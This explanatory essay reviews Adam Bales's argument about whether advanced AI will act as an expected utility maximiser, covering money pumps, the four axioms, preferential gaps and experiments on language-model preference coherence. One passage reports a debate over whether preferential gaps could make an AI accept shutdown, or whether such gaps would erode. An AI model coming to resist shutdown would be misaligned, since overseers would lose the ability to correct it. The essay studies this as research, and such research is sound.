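# Adam Bales on whether advanced AI will avoid exploitation and act as an expected utility maximiser

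## The argument that Bales tests

Adam Bales's philosophy paper *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023) examines the prediction that sufficiently advanced AI systems will act as if they were maximising expected utility. Expected utility is the sum of the values of an act's possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is. The usual argument for the prediction is that an agent that does not maximise expected utility will accept some series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain, and that a highly capable AI would not let this happen. Bales calls this the EU argument and concludes that it fails at each of the three premises he finds in it. However, he thinks the failures are worth studying, and he draws a weaker claim from each. Roughly, he concludes that advanced AI will face some pressure towards approximating a maximiser, but that we can predict little about its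 behaviour from this without knowing something about its goals.

Bales uses "advanced AI" to mean systems that are at least roughly comparable to humans at creative, scientific, economic, political and military thinking. He cites two surveys from 2022 in which the estimated chance of human-level AI reached 50% by 2060 and by 2059 respectively, but he doubts that anyone should rely heavily on them, because experts in machine learning are not necessarily experts in predicting its progress.

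*Philosophical Studies* accepted Bales's paper, *Will AI avoid exploitation?*, on 16 July 2023 and published it online on 5 August. The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford, issued it as working paper 16-2023 that December. In 2025 the paper appeared in volume 182, issue 7 (pages 1519 to 1538), a special issue on AI safety edited by Cameron Kirk-Giannini and Dan Hendrycks, according to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*. One of the editors had announced it as the first paper from the issue in a LessWrong post with the same title. Bales was the institute's assistant director for philosophy, according to Reuben College's *Adam Bales*. He is now at Google DeepMind, according to Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) and his PhilPeople profile.

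### Expected utility and the four axioms

A bet on a fair coin might pay £10 on heads and cost £4 on tails. Multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding the results gives 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, so the bet has an expected monetary value of £3.

Expected utility theory turns this sum into a general account of decisions by changing two things. Money is not all that matters to people, so the theory replaces pounds with utilities, numbers that represent how desirable the agent finds each outcome. And agents seldom know the objective chances, so it replaces those with credences, the agent's own degrees of belief. Write S for the set of possible states of the world, Cr for the agent's credences, U for its utilities, and sₐ for what happens if the agent does act a in state s. Then

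EU(a) = Σ Cr(s) × U(sₐ), summed over every state s in S.

Suppose an agent thinks there is a 0.8 chance of rain. It assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with its hands free, 6 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. Taking it yields a utility of 6 whether or not it rains, so an expected utility maximiser takes the umbrella.

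The standard explanation of why an agent would decide that way starts from preferences, without assuming utilities, and sets out four conditions, or axioms, on how those preferences fit together. The agent has preferences over prospects. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A ≻ B means that the agent strictly prefers prospect A to prospect B, and A ≽ B means that it either prefers A or is indifferent. The expression pA + (1−p)C stands for a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.

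- Completeness: for all A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. Between tea and coffee, the agent prefers one or is indifferent; it never finds the two impossible to compare.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. An agent that likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, likes tea at least as much as water.
- Independence: if A ≻ B, then for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1, pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C. An agent that prefers tea to coffee also prefers a coin flip between tea and water to a coin flip between coffee and water.
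- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. Someone who ranks a day's skiing above a day at home, and a day at home above a broken leg, will go skiing if the risk to the leg is small enough and stay at home if it is large enough.

A representation theorem is a proof that any agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if maximising expected utility. The classic one is John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's, and Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives a compact statement of it. If preferences over prospects L and M satisfy the four axioms, there is a function u that assigns a number to each outcome ω, such that

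L ≽ M exactly when Σ L(ω)u(ω) ≥ Σ M(ω)u(ω).

The left-hand sum is the expected utility of L, and the right-hand sum is the expected utility of M. So the agent's ranking of prospects matches their ranking by expected utility. The function u is unique up to replacing it with au + b, where a > 0, so its zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit.

This result is striking because the axioms neither assign numbers to outcomes nor require any multiplication or addition. But it applies only to agents that satisfy all the axioms, and it leaves open whether any actual agent does. Bales also notes that he assumes throughout, without arguing for it, that it is reasonable to speak of an AI as having credences.

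### Acting as if

Bales interprets the prediction that AI will maximise expected utility as a claim only about the system's choices. They will match the choices it would make if it calculated the expected utility of each available act and picked the act with the highest. The system need not hold an explicit table of credences and utilities or do this calculation. This claim is easier to defend than one that also describes the system's internal workings, and the difference does not matter for forecasting behaviour.

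*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an Arbital essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the gap with an example. Robert, a hospital administrator, wants to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. He accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000, and none of his options falls in between. His decisions fit a price of $510,000 per life and fit $590,000 equally well. Yet Robert may think it taboo to price a life, and may have just rearranged the options until he could find no way to save anyone else. A price can therefore describe his decisions even if he never thought of one.

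Bales treats preferences similarly. In his sense, an AI prefers A to B if it is disposed to choose A over B. He doesn't claim that human preferences are only dispositions to choose, or that AIs have desires. He wants to predict behaviour, and dispositions are enough for that. The objection that machines don't really want anything therefore doesn't defeat the EU argument.

### The money pump

Bales uses a series of trades to illustrate why an AI's dispositions might be expected to satisfy the axioms. An agent starts with an apple. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a banana, another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has an apple again but is three pence poorer, when it could have kept both the apple and the money by doing nothing.

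The problem is that the preferences form a cycle: banana over apple, carrot over banana, and apple over carrot. No assignment of one number to each item can represent them, because the banana's number would have to be higher than the apple's, the carrot's higher than the banana's, and the apple's higher than the carrot's, which would make the apple's number higher than itself. Each trade is attractive on its own, and if the preferences don't change, the same trades will be attractive again once the cycle is complete.

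A series of trades that leads an agent to a guaranteed loss in this way is a money pump. An agent is exploitable, in Bales's sense, if the structure of its preferences makes it willing to accept such a series. This sense is narrower than the everyday one, which also covers a fraudster who lies to a victim about what is for sale. The fraudster exploits the victim's ignorance, so making the victim's preferences more coherent would not help.

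The argument doesn't depend on how much the agent pays or whom it pays. In Yudkowsky's version, which uses pizza toppings instead of fruit, the agent pays a penny for one swap and makes the other two for free, so it ends up with its original slice and a penny less. Yudkowsky also borrows a version without a swindler from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will spend a lot of time taking taxis between the three cities.

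### Three premises

The argument that Bales tests starts from two premises. The exploitability premise is that, for each of the four axioms, there is a money pump that works against agents that violate it. The avoidance premise is that advanced AI will not be exploitable. If an advanced AI violated one of the axioms, it would be exploitable, which contradicts the avoidance premise. So advanced AI will satisfy all four axioms, and by the representation theorem it will act as if maximising expected utility.

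The deduction is valid, but the theorem requires all four axioms, so the argument fails if even one of them lacks a money pump to support it. Bales holds that continuity lacks one.

The avoidance premise rests on what Bales calls optimisation power, the work and resources put into making a system capable. Developers will apply a great deal of it, less capable systems will fall out of use, and AI itself will help to improve its successors. If being exploitable makes a system less competent, this optimisation should tend to remove exploitability. Bales accepts the tendency but doubts that it will make systems fully immune to exploitation, because full immunity has drawbacks and its benefits are smaller than they look.

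Bales adds the informativeness premise, that knowing an AI acts as if maximising expected utility helps to predict what it will do. The EU argument is complete without this premise, but he includes it because a model of AI that yields no predictions would be of little use. He rejects the premise, arguing that any behaviour fits some utility function. Even the fruit trades fit one if the agent's utilities can change from one moment to the next.

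### From Omohundro to Yudkowsky

Bales constructed this three-premise version of the EU argument. He credits the idea to Omohundro's *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007) and *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and its development to Yudkowsky.

Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009) sets out Omohundro's reasoning. A machine built to play chess might get by with a simple goal, but if it also plays checkers, it has to decide how to weigh one game against the other whenever it acts. A utility function expresses those weights. Omohundro then appeals to what he calls "the remarkable expected utility theorem" to say how any agent must behave, which is too strong because the theorem covers only agents that satisfy its axioms. The early literature argued that AI systems would come to satisfy them by modifying themselves. An AI is made of code, so it can rewrite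 itself more easily than a human can, and it would have a reason to remove any preferences that others could exploit. Bales is unsure that AI systems would do this, so he argues from optimisation power instead.

Yudkowsky developed the argument further in a 2015 article, *Sufficiently Optimized Agents Appear Coherent*, and in the essay with the pizza and the hospital, which Bales cites in its 2019 version. The essay does not go through the axioms one by one. In one of its examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. Yudkowsky's general claim is that if no consistent set of relative values can explain a trader's choices, then some other set of trades would have left the trader with more of at least one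 thing and no less of anything else. On this account, utilities are just those relative values expressed in a common unit.

Bales remarks in a note that Yudkowsky's views are more nuanced than the EU argument suggests, and the Arbital essay supports this. Yudkowsky grants there that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems. But if a powerful AI still goes round in circles somewhere, he argues, the circles may be too subtle for humans to notice, and then it may make sense for humans to think of the AI as coherent anyway. A commenter under the LessWrong announcement wished that Bales had said more about this kind of case, and compared it to a poor chess player who may have no better model of a good player than to expect high-scoring moves. Yudkowsky's claim about how humans might think of an AI is much more modest than the avoidance premise, and an objection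 to the premise does not necessarily apply to it.

People still make the blunter version of the argument. Levine, writing in September 2026 for mathematicians with no background in AI safety, states the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and asks why anyone should expect agents to behave as it describes. One reason given is that competition may favour agents that an observer can model well as maximisers, because an agent with intransitive preferences will pay to trade its way round a cycle and end up poorer. Levine claims only that competition may have this effect, and counts the theory's assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback. But the only trade in the passage is the one round a cycle, which concerns transitivity, and the theorem also requires completeness, independence and continuity.

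## What proofs and trading schemes show about the axioms

Bales checks which axioms have a money pump behind them using Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which tries to supply one for each. The book offers pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity. Gustafsson wants to show that violating the axioms is irrational, whereas Bales wants to predict what AI systems will do, and an assumption that is true of rational agents might be false of machines. In a note, Bales says he finds it plausible that the results carry over to AI systems, and he concentrates on continuity because the exploitability premise fails most plainly there.

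### Pumps against an agent that looks ahead

The apple, banana and carrot money pump works only on an agent that considers each offer without looking ahead to the next. An agent that knows all three offers in advance can see that once it holds the carrot, it will pay to get the apple back. Accepting the carrot would therefore leave it with the apple and less money. It prefers the banana to that, so it keeps the banana.

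Gustafsson fixes this by changing the order of the offers. The agent holds the apple and knows that three offers are coming, and that accepting any of them ends the trading. The first is to pay a penny and keep the apple, the second is to swap the apple for a carrot, and the third is to swap it for a banana. If the agent reached the third offer, it would accept, because it prefers bananas to apples. At the second offer, it would therefore take the carrot, since refusing would lead to the banana and it prefers carrots to bananas. This leaves it choosing at the first offer between the carrot and the apple less a penny, and it pays the penny. It could have kept the apple for free by refusing all three offers. This is a forcing money pump, in which the agent's preferences require the losing step. The agent takes that step because it looks ahead.

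A similar scheme can exploit an agent that violates independence. An agent might prefer $1 million for certain to a coin flip for $3 million, because it doesn't want to risk getting nothing, and yet prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Suppose it holds a ticket for the one-in-three chance, which is decided in two stages. It has a two-in-three chance of getting through the first stage, and then a coin is flipped for the $3 million. An exploiter announces that if the agent gets through, he will offer $1 million in place of the flip. The agent knows that it would accept, so its ticket has in effect become a two-in-three chance of $1 million. It likes that less, so it will pay the exploiter to withdraw the offer, which leaves it with the ticket it started with and less money.

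Transitivity is harder to defend, because an agent can violate it without having a cycle of strict preferences. In one of Gustafsson's examples, someone can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar in their coffee and two, or between two and three, but can tell three from one and prefers three. Gustafsson turns the ties into strict preferences by adding small costs. Three lumps less a penny is better than one lump. One lump is as good as two, so it is better than two lumps less half a penny. Two lumps is as good as three, so two lumps less half a penny should be better than three lumps less a penny. These strict preferences form a cycle, so the money pump for cycles applies. The argument assumes that a small cost always breaks a tie, which is a special case of transitivity. Gustafsson admits this and gives a second argument, using gambles, that avoids the assumption.

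### A penny against any risk

Gustafsson's example of a continuity violation is someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one candy bar to sudden death, but will not accept any risk of death, however small, for the sake of the second bar. Call two bars A, one bar B and death C. Bales sets out what follows:

1. A ≻ B ≻ C.
2. B ≻ pA + (1−p)C, for every p strictly between 0 and 1.
3. There is a slightly worse version of A, call it A⁻, such that A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B.
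4. So A⁻ ≻ pA + (1−p)C, for every such p.

The third line is the extra assumption that anyone who strictly prefers one thing to another prefers it by some margin. Let A⁻ be two candy bars less a penny. An agent that holds a gamble between A and C will then pay a penny to swap it for A⁻. It will pay the same penny to avoid a 10% risk of death, a 1% risk, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller risk.

An expected utility maximiser, by contrast, stops paying once the risk of C is small enough. Suppose its utility is linear in money and it rates C as £1,000 worse than A. Removing a 10% risk of C is then worth £100 to it, and removing a 0.01% risk is worth 10p. Removing a risk of 1 in 100,000 is worth exactly a penny, so the agent won't pay a penny to remove any smaller risk. If it rated C as far worse, it would pay to remove smaller risks, but some risks would still be too small to be worth a penny.

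Bales uses the term "quasi-exploitable" for the agent that never stops paying. Its behaviour may look odd, but it does not suffer a guaranteed loss, because each time it pays a penny it eliminates a chance of C.

Because there is no money pump for violations of continuity, Bales says that the exploitability premise is false, or at least that we have no grounds for believing it. The stronger conclusion is correct. Suppose an agent gives avoiding death strict priority over making money, so it compares prospects by their chance of death and looks at expected money only when those chances are equal. Its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but violate continuity. If it faces a finite series of offers, with chance events in between, and knows what they are, each way of responding is a plan with some chance of death and some expected sum of money. There are finitely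 many plans, so at least one of them ranks top. (Bales sets infinite series aside as irrelevant to modelling AI.)

The agent has no reason to abandon a top-ranked plan halfway through. It would do so only for a continuation with a lower chance of death, or with the same chance and more money. But substituting that continuation into the original plan would improve the whole plan in the same respect, which is impossible because no plan beats the top one. A money pump would leave the agent with what it would have had by refusing every offer, minus a sure loss of money. That outcome has the same chance of death as refusing but less money, so the agent ranks it below refusing and won't choose it.

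Gustafsson reports a similar result in a footnote, crediting an unpublished manuscript by Kacper Kowalczyk. The result uses a rule that compares prospects by their chance of the worst outcome, then the next worst, and so on. An agent that follows this rule is a counterexample to the premise, because it satisfies the other three axioms and violates continuity, yet cannot be pumped to a sure loss.

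### Three repairs

Bales considers three ways to rescue the EU argument. One is to claim that advanced AI will also avoid quasi-exploitation, which he doubts. He imagines an AI designed to promote wellbeing, which counts human suffering as bad in proportion to the number of people who suffer. It might assign infinite disvalue to the suffering of infinitely many people, and then it would accept some fixed loss to avoid any chance of that. This design doesn't look incompetent, and the AI wouldn't be easy to swindle. If someone promised it infinite value in return for £100, it would have to consider that they might be lying, and there would probably be a better way to use the £100 to promote infinite value.

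Gustafsson is more critical of such agents. He thinks there is something fanatical about paying any finite sum for an arbitrarily small improvement in the odds. But he concedes that infinite differences in value may justify this, and he says only that his argument seems compelling for agents without such differences. His argument therefore does not count against Bales's AI.

Another repair is to use a model that doesn't need continuity. Mathematicians have had such models since the 1950s, and some drop completeness too. Utilities can be lists of numbers compared in order, much as the agent described earlier checks the chance of death before it looks at money. Bales calls this a powerful solution in one sense, because it no longer matters whether anyone can justify continuity. But he worries that a model with so few constraints may be little use for predicting what an AI will do.

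Another option is to keep continuity as a simplifying assumption, without claiming that exploitation enforces it. Bales thinks this is "worth taking seriously", and it looks like the best of the three. A maximiser that rates death as a trillion pounds worse than a candy bar will pay a penny to avoid any risk above 1 in 100 trillion, so on small payments nobody could distinguish it from the agent with strict priorities. But only the agent with strict priorities would pay a billion pounds to remove a one-in-a-million risk. The simplification therefore does little harm in some settings and misleads in others, and anyone using the model has to know which setting they are in.

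### The egg and the album

All three repairs are most straightforward if the money pumps for the other axioms work, and the pump for completeness is disputed. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), complains that writers on AI safety keep citing theorems that don't exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not about exploitation. Dutch book arguments involve guaranteed losses from bets, but they constrain only an agent's degrees of belief. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. That leaves money-pump arguments, which are not theorems and rest on assumptions that may be false.

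Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Thornley argues that this doesn't follow just from treating preferences as dispositions to choose and making the agent choose something, because there are two ways to lack a preference. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once someone adds a dollar to it. But an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album might prefer neither, and still prefer neither when a dollar comes with the egg. Completeness rules out this second case, called a preferential gap. The gap can show in behaviour, so it differs from indifference even on Bales's reading of preference.

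The simplest pump against such an agent has two steps. The agent has the egg and is offered the album in exchange, which it may accept because it doesn't prefer the egg. It may then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar, because it doesn't prefer the album to that either. If it makes both swaps, it has lost a dollar for nothing. This is the single-souring money pump, and it is non-forcing, meaning that the agent's preferences permit the losing steps but don't require them. Gustafsson agrees that it is a poor way to exploit anyone. The agent might well keep the album, in which case the exploiter has only traded an album for an egg.

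Thornley adds a rule that an agent must never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. This removes even the possibility of loss. An agent that has given up the egg will then refuse an offer that would leave it with the egg but a dollar poorer.

The rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, given three assumptions: its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them. Suppose the rule did require this. Then the agent would have to reject some option X, because X is worse than something it turned down earlier, and take Y instead, although it prefers X to Y. By transitivity, Y would also be worse than what it turned down. So everything on offer would be worse than what it turned down, and an agent that foresaw this would not have turned it down.

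Gustafsson has a stronger pump. The agent owns the egg and knows that four offers are coming, and that accepting any of them ends the trading:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

At the fourth offer the agent might choose either the egg or the album less $1, since it has a gap between them. Refusing the third offer might therefore leave it with the album less $1, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the album, which it would get by accepting. So it would accept the third offer if it got that far. This means that at the second offer it chooses between the egg less $2 and the album, and again it might choose either. Refusing the first offer might therefore leave it with the egg less $2, and can't lead to anything it prefers to the egg less $1, which it would get by accepting. So it accepts the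 first offer and pays $1, although it could have kept the egg for free by refusing every offer.

The reasoning depends on the agent not trusting its later self. Gustafsson defends this with the principle that what it is rational to choose at a given point depends only on the options still available, so earlier refusals are sunk costs. Thornley's rule conflicts with this principle because it makes past refusals count. An agent that follows the rule will not take the album less $1 after refusing the album, or the egg less $2 after refusing the egg less $1, so it can safely refuse all four offers. Gustafsson accepts that the pump fails if rationality requires agents to stick to their plans whenever they don't prefer to deviate, but he sees nothing irrational in deviating.

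Even if it is perfectly rational to ignore past refusals, an AI may be built or trained to take them into account. If it loses less money that way and never has to act against its preferences, it is hard to see what would make it stop.

### Do the gaps close in practice?

Thornley's proof covers an agent that knows every offer in advance. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, extends the result to uncertainty. Petersen's rule tells the agent to pick any currently acceptable plan that was not worse than another such plan at an earlier point. Agents that follow this rule never end up with a plan that is strictly worse than another they could have followed. This holds when chance events occur along the way. If the agent reasons backwards, it holds even when the probability of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The agent's preferences don't have to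 be fully transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

Petersen was answering an objection that Wentworth and Lorell raised in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). Thornley had proposed using preferential gaps to build AI that accepts being shut down, and Wentworth and Lorell argued that such gaps would not last. In their example, John and David share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy. David prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom. As a pair, they prefer pepperoni to mushroom but have a gap between anchovy and each of the others. They get stuck because John vetoes any move from mushroom to anchovy and David vetoes any move from anchovy to pepperoni.

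Both men would do better with a contract in which each gives up his veto with some probability, set so that they get anchovy exactly as often as before. The net effect is that some mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. If this happens a tenth of the time, each man gains 0.1 points of utility on average, since both rate pepperoni one point above mushroom in the example. But the contract fills in the missing preferences, and Wentworth and Lorell conclude that any system with gaps of this kind has an incentive to fill them.

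They admit that the argument is a sketch. It assumes that John and David look ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade, and that they expect the same offers. The lack of foresight matters most. The pair lose out because they refuse every swap they don't prefer, without considering what it might lead to. An agent that follows Petersen's rule can accept anchovy as a step towards pepperoni. It can adopt the same pattern of trades as its plan, so the pair's loss comes from their veto and their lack of foresight, not from the gap in their preferences.

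A subtler worry is that an agent which avoids all such losses will come to act as if its preferences were complete. A geometric argument supports this. Each plan is a point on a graph, with John's expected utility on one axis and David's on the other. If John and David can also randomise between plans, the points fill a convex shape, and any plan that cannot be improved for one without hurting the other lies on its outer edge. Every such plan maximises some weighted sum of the two utilities, so whichever one they adopt, an observer can afterwards describe the pair as a single maximiser with those weights.

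Petersen answers that this confuses what the agent happened to choose with what it had to choose. If a mule that can't compare hay with water sets off towards the hay, we can then predict where it will end up, but it might as easily have gone to the water. Petersen also proves a limit on how far the gaps can close for agents that meet options they had never considered. The gaps don't close at all unless new options appear, and even then the number of mutually incomparable options caps the effect, so some gaps always remain.

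Bales addresses this dispute only in a note. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for his purpose, because he wants to model an AI's behaviour, whereas Thornley asks whether the AI will actually decide by maximising expected utility. Bales doesn't develop the point, but the geometry suggests one way to do so. An AI acts "as if" it maximises expected utility so long as some utility function fits its choices. But that function would depend on which plan the AI happened to adopt, and nobody could work it out beforehand from the AI's preferences.

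### What survives without completeness

Thornley points out that Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms all assume completeness, so they fail without it. This is true of the full axioms, but Gustafsson also argues for weaker versions of two of them without assuming completeness. One argument is against any cycle of preferences that contains at least one strict preference. The other is that an agent which prefers A to B should not prefer a gamble on B to the same gamble on A.

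Thornley's rule doesn't offer an easy way to avoid the argument against cycles. Suppose the agent with cyclic preferences over fruit follows the rule and refuses both the penny deal and the carrot. It must then refuse the banana, because a banana is worse than the carrot it turned down. It keeps the apple without paying anything, but it has chosen an apple over a banana even though it prefers bananas. The agent with the egg and the album never had to choose one option over another that it preferred.

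The trading schemes rule out some preferences but leave room for gaps. Petersen cites a result of Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura that if an agent's preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, the gaps can always be filled in to give a complete and transitive ranking. There may be many such rankings. For example, the agent's preferences fit both a ranking that puts the egg above the album and one that puts it below.

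## Whether AI systems would become immune to exploitation, in argument and in experiment

Even if violating any of the axioms exposed an agent to a money pump, the EU argument would still need the avoidance premise, that advanced AI will not be exploitable. Bales grants that the human work, competition and AI assistance that make systems more capable should also make them less exploitable. But less exploitable systems can still be exploitable, and Bales doubts that any argument shows that advanced AI will become immune.

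### Boards, governments and animals

Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board and have to choose between plans X, Y and Z. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y. Bob ranks them X, Y, Z, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. If the board votes between X and Y, X wins because Alice and Bob prefer it. Y beats Z with the votes of Bob and Carol, and Z beats X with the votes of Alice and Carol. Each director has a transitive ranking, but the board as a whole prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, like the trader with the apple, the banana and the carrot.

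Many company boards vote by majority, which can give them cyclic preferences, even though companies face ruthless competition. Bales, who credits the point to Phil Trammell, infers that these cycles rarely do companies much harm, or that majority voting has benefits that make up for it. Democracies can have cyclic preferences too, since one government may prefer X to Y, the next Y to Z, and the one after that Z to X, yet they survive among military and economic rivals.

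These examples show that competition can leave an exploitable structure in place for a long time. They are weaker evidence about AI, because a company can't retrain its directors to agree with each other, and the directors want a say in its decisions. The developer of a single AI system doesn't obviously face either problem.

Bales also cites the psychologist Keith Stanovich's observation that many animals come closer to satisfying the axioms than humans do. This may be because an intelligent creature draws finer distinctions, so it has more preferences that can conflict. A creature that distinguishes ten options has 120 sets of three in which its preferences could form a cycle, while one that distinguishes a hundred has 161,700. Bales calls these comparisons "handwavey" and gives more weight to costs and benefits.

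### Is full immunity worth having?

An exploitable preference does no harm unless someone exploits it, which requires knowing about the preference and having the means to use it. If an AI has circular preferences about a rare mineral, for example, only someone with access to the mineral can profit. An AI might also go round in circles without any exploiter, like the traveller with the taxis, but Bales expects systems to become immune to this naturally. An exploiter who finds no weakness in an AI's preferences can still lie to it, threaten it or trade on better information.

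This probably understates the danger to an AI. Bales himself notes that an adversary might get hold of its source code. Even without the code, anyone who can query a model can ask it hundreds of thousands of questions and look for inconsistencies in its answers, which is much harder to do with a person.

Immunity also has drawbacks. The effort it takes could instead go into something else, such as making the system better at finance. It also requires a lot of computation. A world described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million possible states, and one described by 60 has more than a billion billion, so exact maximisation soon becomes intractable. An AI that only acts *as if* it were maximising faces the same difficulty, because always matching a maximiser's choices would in effect mean solving the same problem. But the AI could use a coarser description of the world or approximate the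 answer, so Bales treats computation as a real drawback but not as a refutation.

The remaining cost arises when an AI trains its own successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must differ somewhere, so let it prefer A to C. It will then pay to swap C for A. The AI prefers C to A, so from its point of view the successor is paying to make things worse. (This assumes that the AI cares about the outcomes themselves and not about who gets them.)

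Bales concludes that the drawbacks of full immunity plausibly outweigh the benefits. Nobody has quantified either, but this seems right for *full* immunity. The last few inconsistencies are likely to be rare and obscure, so they would take a lot of effort to find and would seldom matter. The argument is much less convincing for large, obvious inconsistencies. For instance, the successor problem arises only if an AI with circular preferences controls what its successor wants, and human developers would have no reason to preserve those preferences.

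Training against inconsistency may also take fewer resources than Bales suggests. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes giving a model artificial choice problems, measuring how far its answers depart from the axioms, and penalising the departure during training. No human has to label the answers, and a computer can calculate some of the penalties quickly. But Andrews points out that a finite set of choices can't test continuity conditions, so this kind of training would also fail to enforce continuity, the axiom that lacks a money pump.

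Bales still accepts that pressure will push AI towards approximating an agent that nobody can exploit, especially in situations it is likely to meet, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. Experiments on language models can test whether more capable systems have moved in that direction.

### Cycles, ladders and mixed rankings

The best evidence that they have comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders to allow for a bias towards the first option. They then sampled sets of three outcomes and looked for cycles. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns of answers are cycles. In the largest models the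 rate fell below 1%.

*Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) also found mostly transitive choices, in ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and 3. The violations occurred only in the chat and instruction-following versions, which had extra training. This fits poorly with the idea that more optimisation means fewer violations. According to Andrews, the experiments in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested all four axioms and found widespread violations, though models that reasoned for longer did substantially better.

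A model with few cycles in its preferences among fixed options might have more when the options change slightly. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this by turning statements from Mazeika's set into ladders of seven versions, or rungs, from least to most attractive. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved A to B. If it prefers B to the improved A, and the improved A to the original, its preferences form a cycle. Each model chose between every rung of 100 ladders and each of 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. This gave 3,000 curves per model, each showing how often the model chose the rungs of one ladder over one statement. A curve passed if the model chose each rung at least as often as the one below it.

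| Model | Curves that passed, reasoning off | Curves that passed, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5-Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |

GPT-5.4-Mini did better than the larger GPT-5.4 whether reasoning was on or off, so coherence on this test does not simply rise with size. Reasoning helped every GPT-5.4 model a lot but made GLM-4.5 worse. The models ordered the rungs correctly about 97% of the time when they compared them directly, so disagreement about which rungs were better can't explain their failures.

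These percentages are hard to turn into a risk of exploitation, though. One changed answer out of 20 can make a curve fail without creating a cycle. The test is also lenient, because flat curves pass. Opus 4.6 got the top score, but only 58% of its curves with reasoning on had a statistically significant trend, the lowest share in the study, so some of its apparent coherence may be indifference to the changes.

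The models might also have one stable ranking, with inconsistencies that are random slips. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this on seven open-weight models. The models compared jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and isotope half-lives, with 50 items per task. If a model has one ranking plus independent noise, and it picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, it should pick A over C at least 90% of the time. A rate of 60% would break this condition without producing a cycle, so a model can fail this test and still do well on Mazeika's measure.

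All seven models broke the condition more than noise could explain, even when the wording and order of the question stayed the same. Some failures were cycles. In dilemmas about a runaway car, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive, the executive before an old woman, and the old woman before the athlete.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model contains several consistent rankings and that a different one may determine each choice. Such a mixture often predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking did. If the researchers are right, a language model looks somewhat like Alice, Bob and Carol's board, and the comparison with companies is better than it first seemed. But a mixture can't fully explain the results, because a single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks, yet the model still broke the condition. They also concede that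 correlated noise could look like a mixture.

### Mistakes and forecasts

Bales mentions a 2023 essay by the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, which proposed the "hot mess" theory that more intelligent entities behave less coherently. The essay reported a survey in which one group of people ranked animals, humans, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

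Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on AI itself. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into a consistent part (bias) and an inconsistent part (variance):

error = bias² + variance.

They measure incoherence as variance divided by total error. A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose mistakes have no consistent direction scores 1.

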